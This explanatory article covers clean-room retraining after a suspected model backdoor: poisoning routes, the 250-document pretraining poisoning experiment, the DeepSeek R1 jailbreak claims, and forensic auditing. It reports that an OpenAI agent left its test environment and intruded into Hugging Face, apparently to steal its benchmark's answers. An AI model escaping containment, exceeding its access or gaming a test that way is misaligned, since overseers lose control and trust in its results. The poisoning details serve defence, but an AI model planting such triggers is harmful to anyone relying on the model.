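# Clean-room retraining of machine-learning models after a suspected compromise

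## What clean-room retraining is and what it responds to

Clean-room retraining means training a machine-learning model again, after a suspected compromise, from data and code whose origin and integrity the developer has checked. The developer does this in an isolated environment, the clean room, where few people have access and all access is logged. The developer takes the suspect model, the one they believe someone has tampered with, out of service and aims to replace it with a model built without anything the attacker touched.

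The usual reason for clean-room retraining is a suspected backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only under conditions an attacker chose. The input or circumstance that activates it is called the trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code except when a user's files contain a certain company name. Because the model behaves normally otherwise, it can pass ordinary tests, and a developer who suspects one backdoor often cannot tell where it sits in the model or whether there are others. Retraining from clean inputs avoids that search, but it requires another training run, and the result can be trusted only as far as the claim that the inputs are clean.

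The procedure has no settled name. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), uses the phrase "retrain from trusted baselines", and the trade site NHIMG writes of "provenance-first recovery". No developer appears to have published a full account of carrying out the procedure, so what is known about it comes from laboratory experiments on backdoors, published recommendations, and inference from what security teams do with compromised servers. These sources deserve different amounts of trust, and a recommendation is not evidence that the procedure works if nobody has publicly tried it.

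### Related practices and the origin of the idea

Developers routinely retrain models. A fraud detector, for example, loses accuracy as fraudsters change their methods, so its owner retrains it on recent transactions with the same scripts, storage and staff. Routine retraining assumes that the training pipeline can be trusted. The pipeline is everything that turns raw data into a released model: collection, filtering, labelling, code, machines, checkpoints and release steps. After a suspected compromise, the developer can no longer make that assumption, and running the pipeline again could reproduce the backdoor. Attackers can also plant a backdoor during routine retraining. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) studies this for intrusion-detection systems, which flag hostile network traffic. The attacker uses clean-label poisoning,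 in which the planted examples carry correct labels, so checking the labels does not reveal them.

Two other practices use the term "clean room" but have little in common with clean-room retraining. In clean-room software design, one team studies an existing program and describes what it does, and a separate team that has never seen the original code writes a new program from that description. The separation is a defence against a copyright claim. Phoenix Technologies cloned the start-up software of the IBM PC this way in the 1980s. A data clean room is a service that protects privacy by letting two organisations, such as a retailer and an advertiser, analyse their combined records without either seeing the other's raw data.

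Clean-room retraining descends more directly from the isolated recovery environment used in ordinary incident response. Once an intruder has had administrator rights on a company's network, the security team cannot trust the machines it would normally use for repairs. So it sets up a separate network, installs operating systems from known-good copies, restores backups there, scans them, issues new passwords and keys, and only then reconnects anything. If the intruder was present for three months, the backups from those months may contain the intruder's changes, so the team has to find one that predates the break-in.

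Most of this carries over to models. The backup that predates the break-in corresponds to the last trusted point, the latest moment before which the evidence indicates that nobody had tampered with the pipeline. The lineage is inferred from the similarity between the two procedures, not from a documented history. A security team can compare a restored system file byte for byte with the vendor's copy, but the same check is not possible for a retrained model because nobody has a reference copy of the weights that an honest training run would have produced.

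### How tampering gets into a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights or parameters, and fixed arithmetic that turns a text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training usually starts from random weights. A program feeds the model a batch of text, computes a loss *L* that measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

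*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∇*L*(*w*(old))

Here ∇*L*, the gradient, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times. No part of the calculation depends on who wrote the text or why. If a few documents pair an unusual string with a particular behaviour, the loss on those documents falls when the model produces that behaviour after the string. If the string appears nowhere else, training on the clean data does almost nothing to discourage that response to it.

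Data poisoning means placing or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. In conventional software, a backdoor is code that a reviewer could in principle read. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that poisoned examples leave no comparable trace in the finished model, because their effect is spread through what the model has learned.

Data is the best-studied route for compromising a model, but not the only one. A memorandum on poisoning from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) covers public datasets, the model supply chain, insiders, crowdsourced labelling and intermediate data processing. Going through the pipeline in order helps when planning a retraining.

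Public data comes first, since anyone can publish a web page that a crawler may later collect. Some large datasets are mostly lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the list is compiled and before a developer downloads it. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces case records from MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems), describes researchers who looked for expired domains that had once hosted dataset content. For ten popular web-scale datasets, they found enough of these domains for sale to carry out a poisoning attack.

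Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a general model to a task, uses smaller and often private datasets, so insiders and contractors pose a greater risk. Developers also download fine-tuning data. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attacker who uploads a poisoned set of worked reasoning examples to a public repository. The questions are genuine and the final answers are correct, but the attacker hides the planted behaviour in the reasoning between them. Models trained on these examples still do well on standard benchmarks.

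Attackers can also corrupt the labels. A paid rater who marks harmful answers as good whenever a certain phrase appears can teach the model that association without writing any documents. The filters that select training data are also vulnerable. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional attack, set in 2028, in which intelligence operatives break into an AI company, learn how its filters work, and flood public code repositories with poisoned data that passes them. An intruder with write access could instead change the filter directly.

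Training code is easy to overlook. A few lines added to the data-loading script could insert poisoned examples in memory while leaving every dataset file on disk unchanged. CoSAI also lists attacks on the software libraries that an AI system depends on. An attacker can also bypass training and replace the finished weights. PromptRiskDB describes an exercise called PoisonGPT, in which researchers published an altered model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name resembling that of a genuine repository. The altered model performed as well as the original. Hugging Face disabled the researchers' repository after they disclosed the exercise.

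Clean data therefore fixes only some of these problems. Training on verified text will produce another backdoored model if the loading script has been doctored, which is the main argument for rebuilding the training environment as well as the dataset.

Working out which entry point an attacker used depends on records of the pipeline's artefacts. An artefact is any stored product of the pipeline, such as a dataset file, a script, a container image (a packaged software environment) or a set of weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment in training, usually with the state of the optimiser, the part of the program that computes each update. An artefact's provenance is the record of where it came from and what people did to it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature is a value that the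 holder of a private key computes from a file. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, which ties the file to the key holder. A manifest is a signed list of artefacts with the hash and origin of each.

None of these tools can show that a file was harmless to begin with. If a developer computes the hash after the poisoning, the poisoned file will match it.

### The 250-document experiment

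Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Earlier work on how much poisoned pretraining data an attacker needs assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the data, for example 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be safer, because 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which came to about 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller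 models on half and double that amount of text. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each dataset. This gave 24 configurations, and they trained each with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was deliberately crude: on meeting the trigger, the model should produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continued with the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), and ended with 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. To measure success the team took 300 clean text openings, let the model continue each one with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

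perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *i*) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The team treated a rise of more than 50 as a visible breakdown of the text.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 when training ended. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the larger model's training data. Anthropic's account of the same work plots success against the number of poisoned documents a model has been trained on so far, and the curves for different amounts of clean data rise at roughly the same point.

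Two further sets of runs tested whether this result was specific to gibberish output. The team resumed training of Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run, and planted a trigger that switches the output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears, again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one batch. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the association.

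The researchers then turned to fine-tuning, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, through OpenAI's public interface, GPT-3.5-turbo. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The fine-tuned Llama model still refused when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar-looking string, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

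Inspecting a large dataset by hand is unlikely to uncover a few poisoned documents. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens holds about 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones are roughly one in a million. A reviewer who reads 10,000 documents chosen at random has about a 1% chance of seeing even one poisoned document, and would still have to recognise it.

The experiment has limits. Its largest model has 13 billion parameters, so Banerjee and Aarne go beyond the data when they take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size". Gibberish and language switching are simple behaviours, and Anthropic cautions that earlier work found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safety rules. The experiment tests harmful compliance only when the attacker plants it during fine-tuning, not during pretraining. The pretrained models also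 never went through the safety training that commercial models receive, so whether the backdoors would survive it remains an open question. The team states that it did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack.

The set-up also guarantees the attacker a place in the dataset. Anthropic argues that getting in is the harder part in practice, though it may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That share of Dolma is an upper estimate, but it is more than a thousand times the share that was enough against the 13-billion-parameter model.

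### The DeepSeek R1 report

People cite DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as the real-world case of poisoning. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported that R1 dropped its safety refusals when given a single sentence, which told it to research what Pliny says about "liberating" models and then liberate itself. Pliny is a pseudonymous researcher who publishes jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safety training. Figueroa and Pliny said the sentence worked without a live internet connection, and they concluded that R1 must have trained on Pliny's public GitHub repository of jailbreaks.

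This is weak evidence. One of the two authors owns the repository in question. They infer the cause from the fact that the prompt works, but R1 could also have absorbed Pliny's reputation from general web discussion, or any request to act like a liberated model might have worked as well. They could easily have run the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's, but they report no controlled test, no look at the training data and no confirmation from DeepSeek.

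The Stack, a technology news site, covered a similar stunt from the same weeks, Pliny's jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max model. Some observers attributed it to poisoned training data, but Vitaly Simonovich of the security firm Cato Networks called it indirect prompt injection. He said the model's search tool fetched Pliny's text while the model was answering, and the model followed it. He added that this could turn into data poisoning if a model were trained on the repositories containing that text. His explanation does not directly apply to R1, which supposedly ran offline, though nobody has independently confirmed that either.

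Later accounts omit this doubt. Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", citing only the post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator. Lakera, a security vendor, describes prompts hidden in code comments, but the original post mentions code snippets only as a place where someone could hide such instructions. The R1 case is a plausible report of contaminated training data, but it is not a documented backdoor and does not justify an expensive retraining.

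### What public guidance asks for

CoSAI's framework, dated 27 October 2025 on its cover, adapts the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's general incident-response guidance, SP 800-61r3, to AI systems. For recovery, CoSAI advises teams to recreate or retrain the model from trusted baselines, test it for robustness and bias, and validate checkpoints against performance and fairness thresholds before full release. It also recommends making forensic copies, including copies of the weights, before containment begins, and removing poisoned data afterwards.

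All of this is sensible but brief. The recovery guidance includes no test for whether a baseline can be trusted and does not describe the environment in which retraining should happen.

The framework's sample playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures in a machine-readable format, would be the natural place for such detail. The one on poisoned training data has two working steps. A script scans the dataset for shifts in distribution and odd labels, with a default anomaly threshold of 0.85. A person then reviews the anomaly scores and confirms how likely poisoning is. The playbook ends after this review, whatever the person concludes. CoSAI classifies it as a detection playbook, which explains why it has no recovery steps. But CoSAI's playbook for attacks on an agent's stored memory also covers quarantine, analysis and repair, and the library has no equivalent for a poisoned model.

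In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a slide presentation from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, Brennen (2026) lists nine topics for an AI incident policy. They include how to reproduce and verify an incident and how to keep a chain of custody for affected systems and data, but not retraining. Brennen also recommends a containment plan for every system before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. Of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, she reports that 95% involved no attacker. The count probably misses some backdoors, which are hard to notice, but strange behaviour alone is still a poor reason to assume sabotage when deciding whether to retrain.

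It is unclear whether any standard defines the whole procedure. NHIMG says there is "no universal standard for this yet", but that claim comes from an undated trade page, which can't establish what every standards body has published. CoSAI names retraining as a recovery step without explaining how to do it, and Brennen's nine topics don't include it. The following order is therefore an inference, based partly on this guidance and partly on how security teams rebuild compromised computer systems.

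1. Secure the evidence, then audit the pipeline and its storage.
2. Trace the bad behaviour back to training data where possible.
3. Choose between rollback, repair and full retraining.
4. Establish which data can count as verified, meaning that it has passed stated checks of integrity, origin and content.
5. Build the clean room from trusted parts and restrict access to it.
6. Run the training and keep proof of what ran.
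7. Test the new model before returning it to service.

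## Securing evidence and auditing the pipeline and storage

A developer who suspects a backdoor has to stop the model, and perhaps an intruder, from doing more harm. They also have to keep the pipeline unchanged, or they may never find out what happened. Published AI guidance lists records worth preserving but gives little help with interpreting them, so the developer has to take most of the audit methods from ordinary computer forensics.

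### The first hours

The first step is to take the suspect model out of service, although a lighter response is enough for many AI faults. Microsoft's guidance for security teams recommends blocking known bad inputs, applying filters and restricting access within the first hour. Blocking known inputs does little against a backdoor, because the developer rarely knows the trigger. The developer can move users to an older version of the model, but nobody knows whether that version is clean until the audit has dated the tampering. If the service has to keep running, it makes sense to limit what the older model can do, for example by requiring a person to approve its actions.

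Forensic teams next copy the evidence, before anyone repairs anything, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. A machine's working memory is lost when it loses power. Training jobs often run in temporary containers, which many clusters delete when the job ends, along with any logs inside them. Disks, datasets and finished weights last longer, so they can wait a few hours. A machine image, which is a complete copy of a machine's disk, preserves the installed software and settings as well as the data.

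The team should also switch off automatic deletion, because training scripts often keep only the last few checkpoints and storage services may erase old logs on a schedule. Either can destroy evidence before the team has copied it.

Records of the bad behaviour need the same care. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so CoSAI advises keeping raw outputs with the prompts and settings that produced them. If a backdoor is suspected, the original conversation may be the only place the trigger appears.

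Copies of the evidence vary widely in size. The largest model in the 250-document experiment has about 26 gigabytes of weights at two bytes per parameter, and about one terabyte of training text at roughly four bytes per token. Larger developers may hold far more data and dozens of checkpoints, which could take days to copy. Many storage services can instead lock files in place by keeping every old version and blocking deletion until a set date. This is faster, but the evidence stays in an account that the intruder may control. Logs, manifests and the suspect weights are small enough to be worth copying elsewhere.

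The team then revokes credentials (passwords, access tokens and keys), including those that programs use to log in to other programs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that after an intrusion in July 2026, the company revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT services firm, reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding the traffic. Replacing only the credentials found in a first search could therefore leave most of the stolen ones working.

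If an intruder could have used a key that signs manifests, the team has to revoke it and treat every signature made with it since the possible break-in as unproven.

From the first copy onwards, the team keeps a chain of custody, a record of who held each piece of evidence and what they did with it. For a weights file, the team might record that two named engineers copied it from the model registry at 09:40 UTC on 3 June, along with its hash and which write-protected disk holds it. Analysts work on a second copy, and the team records each handover in a separate entry. The team can later recompute the hash to show that the file has not changed since 09:40. Since the culprit may be an employee, nobody who could write to the pipeline should keep the evidence.

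### Containment and evidence

Guidance differs on whether to contain the intrusion or preserve evidence first. Microsoft's rule is "Containment before investigation", with the investigation running alongside, while CoSAI puts forensic copies before containment. Making copies while an intruder is still active gives the intruder more time, but shutting machines down and rebuilding them can destroy the evidence of what the intruder changed. Without that evidence, the developer may have to distrust the whole pipeline.

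Many containment measures destroy very little evidence, so containment and preservation conflict less than they seem to. Withdrawing a model from its users leaves the weights in place. Disconnecting a machine from the network but leaving it on stops most remote access and keeps its memory intact. These measures can be taken immediately. Wiping disks, reinstalling systems, deleting suspicious data and overwriting the current model should wait until the evidence has been copied. This division is an inference from general forensic practice, but it is consistent with both rules.

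If an intruder is deleting files, the team has to cut off access immediately and accept some loss of evidence. If the intruder seems inactive, the team might want to watch first to learn which accounts the intruder uses. Brennen includes this choice, "surveillance vs. interdiction", among the topics an AI incident policy should settle in advance. For a training pipeline, the case for watching is weak unless the team can keep the intruder away from the data and weights, because every hour of access adds to what the audit must cover.

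An attacker who planted poisoned documents on the public web months ago may have no access to cut off. In that case, once the suspect model is offline, the team has time to copy everything properly.

Responders also change the systems they are investigating. They disable accounts, move files and restart services, and a month later those actions can look like the intruder's. A log of every containment step, with the time and the person responsible, lets auditors tell the two apart.

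### The inventory and the logs

The audit starts with an inventory of artefacts, which is simplest to build by working backwards from the suspect model. The hash of the model's weights should match an entry in the model registry, the catalogue of model versions. That entry should identify the training run, and the run's record should identify the code version, container image, settings, starting checkpoint and dataset. Each dataset should be traceable to its raw sources, the filters applied to them and any human labels.

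Few developers will be able to complete every link. A checkpoint with no recorded run, or a dataset that nobody remembers making, may result from untidy work rather than tampering. It still goes on the list as unexplained, because the developer cannot rely on it later.

The team then collects access and change logs for every system in the inventory. Object storage, which usually holds datasets, keeps each file as a separate named object. A scheduler assigns training jobs to machines.

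| System | Events to collect | What deserves a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Object storage | Writes, deletions, permission changes | A change to a dataset after the team froze it |
| Code repository | Uploads, merges, changes to review rules | A merge without the usual second reviewer |
| Labelling tool | Label edits by account and time | Many edits after the final quality check |
| Scheduler | Jobs, commands, data locations, restarts | A run that nobody requested |
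| Model registry | Uploads, new releases, deletions | Weights that did not come from a recorded run |

Any of these events can have an innocent explanation, so the auditors look for a matching work ticket, a message or a person who remembers making the change. They also compare logs from different systems. If the scheduler recorded a job reading one dataset and the storage service recorded the same job reading another, at least one record is wrong or incomplete. Cross-checking works best when different people administer the two systems, because a single stolen account is then less likely to have permission to edit both logs.

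There can be too many recorded events for people to read. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 events and says the work took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model. Running this model on its own machines also kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house. Logs can contain text written by the attacker, and CoSAI warns that AI-based forensic tools can become targets. The analysis model should therefore run in an isolated environment, and a person should check its important findings against the original records.

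Having the records does not guarantee that anyone notices the problem. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems produced warning signals during the intrusion, but nobody connected them in time.

### The ByteDance intern

Logs are harder to interpret when the suspect had permission to use the system. The best-known public accusation of this kind involves ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August. It said, as quoted in Futurism, that the intern "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in the commercial technology team. It also said the interference did not affect its commercial projects, online business or large models.

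Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, describes the team as responsible for advertising technology. TechNode (2024) reports ByteDance's statement that the intern had not worked in its AI Lab, and Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training* says that the company informed the intern's university.

it-daily's *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars* traces rumours of a much larger incident to technology forums and the social network Weibo. In that version, an intern unhappy with how resources were allocated had manipulated code and disrupted training on more than 8,000 H100 GPUs, the specialised chips used to train models, causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Futurism mentions another rumour, that the intern had stolen thousands of GPUs. DIGIT cites media reports that the intern claimed to have inserted malicious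 code, and quotes ByteDance calling the figures for chips and losses "seriously exaggerated". Fortune nevertheless ran Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, under a headline that gave $10 million in damages as fact.

ByteDance's account is the better source for the dismissal and the intern's role. It is weaker evidence on the extent of the harm, because the company had a reason to minimise it and made its statement after the rumours had spread. The phrase "seriously exaggerated" also does not rule out a smaller loss. The coverage contains no logs or changed code that an outsider could check.

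Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. ByteDance's description of the incident fits sabotage, and nothing in it suggests a backdoor. The case shows why auditors have to check whether each change was part of the person's work, as well as whether the person's account had permission to make it.

### Comparing hashes with a Merkle tree

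Logs record the changes that a system detected. As a separate check, the team can recompute the hash of every stored file and compare it with the value in the manifest. A mismatch means the file has changed since the manifest was made, even if the logs don't record a change.

The manifest is the weak point, because someone who can alter a data file and also replace its hash in the manifest leaves no mismatch to detect. A Merkle tree reduces this problem by condensing the whole list of files into one short hash, the root, which the developer can store separately.

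With four files, A, B, C and D, the construction takes three steps, where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end.

1. Hash each file: *a* = *H*(A), *b* = *H*(B), *c* = *H*(C), *d* = *H*(D).
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair: *p* = *H*(*a* ‖ *b*), *q* = *H*(*c* ‖ *d*).
3. Join those two results and hash them again: root = *H*(*p* ‖ *q*).

Suppose somebody alters file C. Then *c* changes, which changes *q* and the root. An auditor who rebuilds the tree from the current files sees that the new root differs from the trusted one. The auditor then compares the old and new values of *p*. They match, so A and B are intact and the change lies under *q*. Comparing the old and new values of *c* identifies C as the altered file.

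Each comparison below the root halves the number of files that could contain the change. With one million files, the tree has 20 levels of pairing, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, so finding one altered file takes about 20 comparisons. Finding several altered files takes several such searches.

The search needs the old tree as well as the old root. The tree can come from an untrusted disk because the auditor can check it from the root down during the search. The two stored hashes under the root must combine to give the trusted root, and each pair below them must combine to give its parent. If an attacker has altered the stored tree, this check fails, and the auditor knows that something has changed but needs another copy of the tree to find out where.

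These comparisons are reliable only if a trusted copy of the root was kept outside the storage being checked. An attacker who controls all the storage can change a file, rebuild the tree and save the new root next to it, and every comparison will then succeed. The trusted root could be kept by an outside auditor, on paper in a safe, or in a public log whose old entries cannot be edited. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the root is only 32 bytes long, so it is easy to keep several copies.

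Needing only 20 comparisons saves the auditor little time, because rebuilding the tree still requires reading and hashing all one million files, which is the slow part. Comparing a million pairs of hashes is quick. The tree saves more when someone wants to check a single file. They need only that file, the trusted root and 20 neighbouring hashes (640 bytes with SHA-256), not the other 999,999 files or the full manifest. Two sites can also find the differences between their copies of a dataset by exchanging a small number of hashes.

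### Code, dependencies and filter settings

The auditors next review the code, starting with the version that produced the suspect model. Git, the most widely used system for tracking code, gives every saved change (a commit) an identifier computed from the files and the preceding commit. If the training run's record contains that identifier, the auditors can retrieve that exact version and compare it with the last one the team reviewed. They should take the identifier from a record outside the repository, or from an employee's older copy, in case someone has rewritten the repository's history. The author's name on a commit is only text the author's computer supplied, so the server's login records are better evidence of who uploaded it.

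Auditors should first review commits to the scripts that load, mix, filter and label data, because a small change there can affect everything the model learns. They should then review changes to the scripts that save checkpoints or publish weights. The auditors also need to confirm that the machines ran the reviewed code. A container image can hold a different version from the one in the repository, so they should extract the code from the preserved image and compare it with the repository.

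The auditors check how the pipeline requested each of its dependencies, which are the outside software, models and datasets it uses. reddotrocket's *Silent Injection* explains that a Hugging Face model download pinned to a particular commit hash keeps returning the same files even if the owner later changes the repository, while a request for the current version returns whatever is there that day. If the pipeline requested the current version, the auditors need the download date and, ideally, the downloaded file, because today's copy may be different. A commit hash, like any hash, does not show that the chosen version was harmless.

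Filter settings are easy to miss because they often sit in configuration files that people change without a full code review. The auditors list every threshold, approved source and exception, along with the date and reason for each change. They also compare the document counts from each filtering stage over time. If a filter normally keeps 40% of the documents from one source but kept 95% in one month, someone should be able to explain the difference.

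A stronger test is to rerun the reviewed filtering code on the preserved raw data and compare the hashes of the output with those of the stored dataset. This works only if the code produces identical output each time. Random sampling, changed software versions or a different file processing order can cause harmless mismatches. If the hashes match, that is direct evidence that the stored dataset came from the raw data through the expected steps.

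### The timeline and the last trusted point

The auditors then combine the findings into one timeline. They convert all timestamps to a single standard, usually UTC, and note any machine whose clock was wrong. They also mark the periods for which no log survives, since missing logs could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of activity.

In an invented example, the audit produces these dates:

- 10 January: the team freezes the dataset and gives its Merkle root to an outside auditor.
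- 20 January: the team reviews the training code, settings and container image, and the outside auditor records their hashes.
- 15 February: the surviving access logs begin.
- 10 March: a contractor's account logs in from an unfamiliar address.
- 12 March: the same account changes the data-loading script without review.
- 20 March: training of the suspect model begins.
- 15 May: a user reports strange behaviour.

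The last trusted point is 20 January, seven weeks before the unfamiliar login on 10 March. It is the last date with independent evidence for every part. The outside auditor recorded the code, settings and image that day, and the dataset still matches its root from 10 January, so the team can also treat the dataset as unchanged on 20 January. Choosing 9 March, the day before the login, would be unsafe because the login is only the first visible suspicious event. The logs begin on 15 February, so someone could have changed the pipeline before then without leaving a trace in them.

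The artefacts in a pipeline can have different last trusted points, and the last trusted point for the whole pipeline cannot be later than the earliest of them. Keeping a separate date for each artefact is useful because the developer may be able to reuse a dataset with good evidence even if the training code has none. If an essential part has no evidence, the pipeline has no last trusted point, and the team should report that instead of choosing a plausible date.

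If the 12 March script turns out to be harmless, the audit has found an unauthorised change but not the cause of the strange behaviour. The team then has to keep looking, possibly in data collected long before January.

### What Hugging Face reported about its files

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's systems provides a public example of an integrity check on a very large store of models and data. The intruder was an AI agent that had left its test environment while OpenAI was testing it on a cybersecurity benchmark. Many developers download models and datasets from Hugging Face, so tampering there could have reached their pipelines.

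In its first statement, on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the platform). It also said it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. The second claim is stronger, because a company can find no evidence of tampering after either a thorough check or a limited one, and the statement does not describe how Hugging Face checked the hosted models and datasets.

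Hugging Face published a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. To build the timeline, they matched the platform's records against some of the agent's own logs, which they had obtained from an outside machine it had used.

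According to the summary, the agent accessed five customer datasets, apparently related to the benchmark's solutions, and the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. Hugging Face believes the agent wanted to steal the answers to its own test. If so, it had little reason to plant anything in hosted models, but this motive was inferred from logs and doesn't prove what happened to the files.

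News coverage made the finding sound broader. Goldman and Gold (2026) wrote in the CNN report *The OpenAI lab leak was more extensive than we thought* that the agents "never compromised or accessed any customer-facing models or data". This conflicts with the company's summary, which counts the five datasets as customer content.

noze gives more detail on the software checks. The agent did obtain permission to write to the company's source code, but the review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to the automated build process. The published container images and packages matched their expected hashes. An internal database showed reads but no writes. noze also points out that the report came from the victim and that no independent forensic confirmation had yet appeared. Hugging Face had said in its first statement that it was working with outside specialists.

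Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls these "bounded findings" because they cover only the machines and logs the investigators examined. The absence of an unauthorised package does not mean the intruder lacked the access to make one. The published evidence supports the view that the intrusion did not alter hosted models or datasets. A developer who downloaded a model during those five days and has a hash from before 9 July can check their own copy instead of relying on the company's finding.

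### What defeats the audit

An audit can fail even when the team does every step correctly, and the most serious case is when the intruder could change both the artefacts and the records that describe them. A digital signature on the manifest helps only if the intruder could not use the signing key, and write-protected logs help only if the intruder could not turn the protection off. Banerjee and Aarne call for tamper-proof logging and auditable records of where data came from, but a developer has to set these up before the incident. After a break-in, the most reliable records are usually those held by people or organisations the intruder could not reach.

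Logs may also be missing. Some cloud services log changes to accounts and permissions by default but log individual file reads and writes only if the customer has turned that on. Other logs may have been deleted at the end of their retention period. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional attack, the company discovers its backdoored coding model nine months after releasing it. A company that kept logs for 90 days would have none from the training run or the first six months after release. Microsoft notes that privacy protections such as minimal logging and short retention also leave less evidence for investigators, and it advises companies to resolve that conflict before an incident. One compromise is to delete users' conversations early but keep, for several years, records of who changed the data, code and weights.

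Backups help only if a clean one survives. If a company keeps nightly backups for 30 days and the attacker altered the data 40 days ago, no clean backup remains. The attacker may also have been able to change the backups if the same administrator account controlled both them and the data. Before using a backup, the team should compare it with a root hash or manifest from an independent source, because its date alone is weak evidence that it is clean.

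Data that was already bad when the developer first hashed it passes all of these checks. The root hash matches, the logs show an ordinary download, and the code contains no unauthorised change. If an audit finds nothing wrong but the model still misbehaves, poisoned source data is one of the main remaining explanations, and the developer can find it only by examining the content of the training examples.

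## Tracing bad behaviour back to training data

Investigators examining the training data usually have a few bad outputs with the prompts that produced them, the suspect weights and a copy of the training set. They can trace a bad output to the training examples that caused it, or recover the trigger from the weights and then search the data for it.

Sometimes a user's report contains the trigger. If the trigger is a rare string, a text search can find every document that contains it, even in a terabyte of text, and provenance records show where those documents came from. The methods below are for cases where nobody knows the trigger or the search finds nothing. Researchers developed the output-to-data methods mostly on classifiers, which assign an image or file to one of a fixed set of categories, and the results carry over only partly to language models.

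### Poison Forensics

Poisoned examples work as a group. Removing one usually changes very little, so testing examples one at a time can miss them all, and there are far too many possible groups to test each one. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems by discarding harmless examples until only the suspicious ones remain.

The method starts from one attack input *x* and the wrong label *y* that the model gave it. Training without the poisoned examples should make the model less confident in that wrong label. Training without innocent examples should leave its confidence the same or raise it, because the poison then makes up a larger share of the data. So a group of examples counts as innocent if

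*L*(*F*(*x*), *y*) ≥ *L*(*F*₋(*x*), *y*)

Here *F* is the suspect model, *F*₋ is the model trained without the group, and *L* is the loss measured against the wrong label, which is low when the model confidently gives that label. The procedure runs in rounds:

1. For each training example, compute a gradient that estimates how removing the example would shift the weights of the model's last layer. The calculation uses a "no knowledge" label, which gives every category the same probability.
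2. Split the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Simulate training without one cluster. Full retraining would be slow, so the program fine-tunes the suspect model to give equal probabilities on that cluster and the original labels on everything else.
4. If the loss on the attack input does not rise, mark the cluster as innocent and set it aside.
5. Split what remains and repeat until neither cluster can go. The examples left over are the suspected poison.

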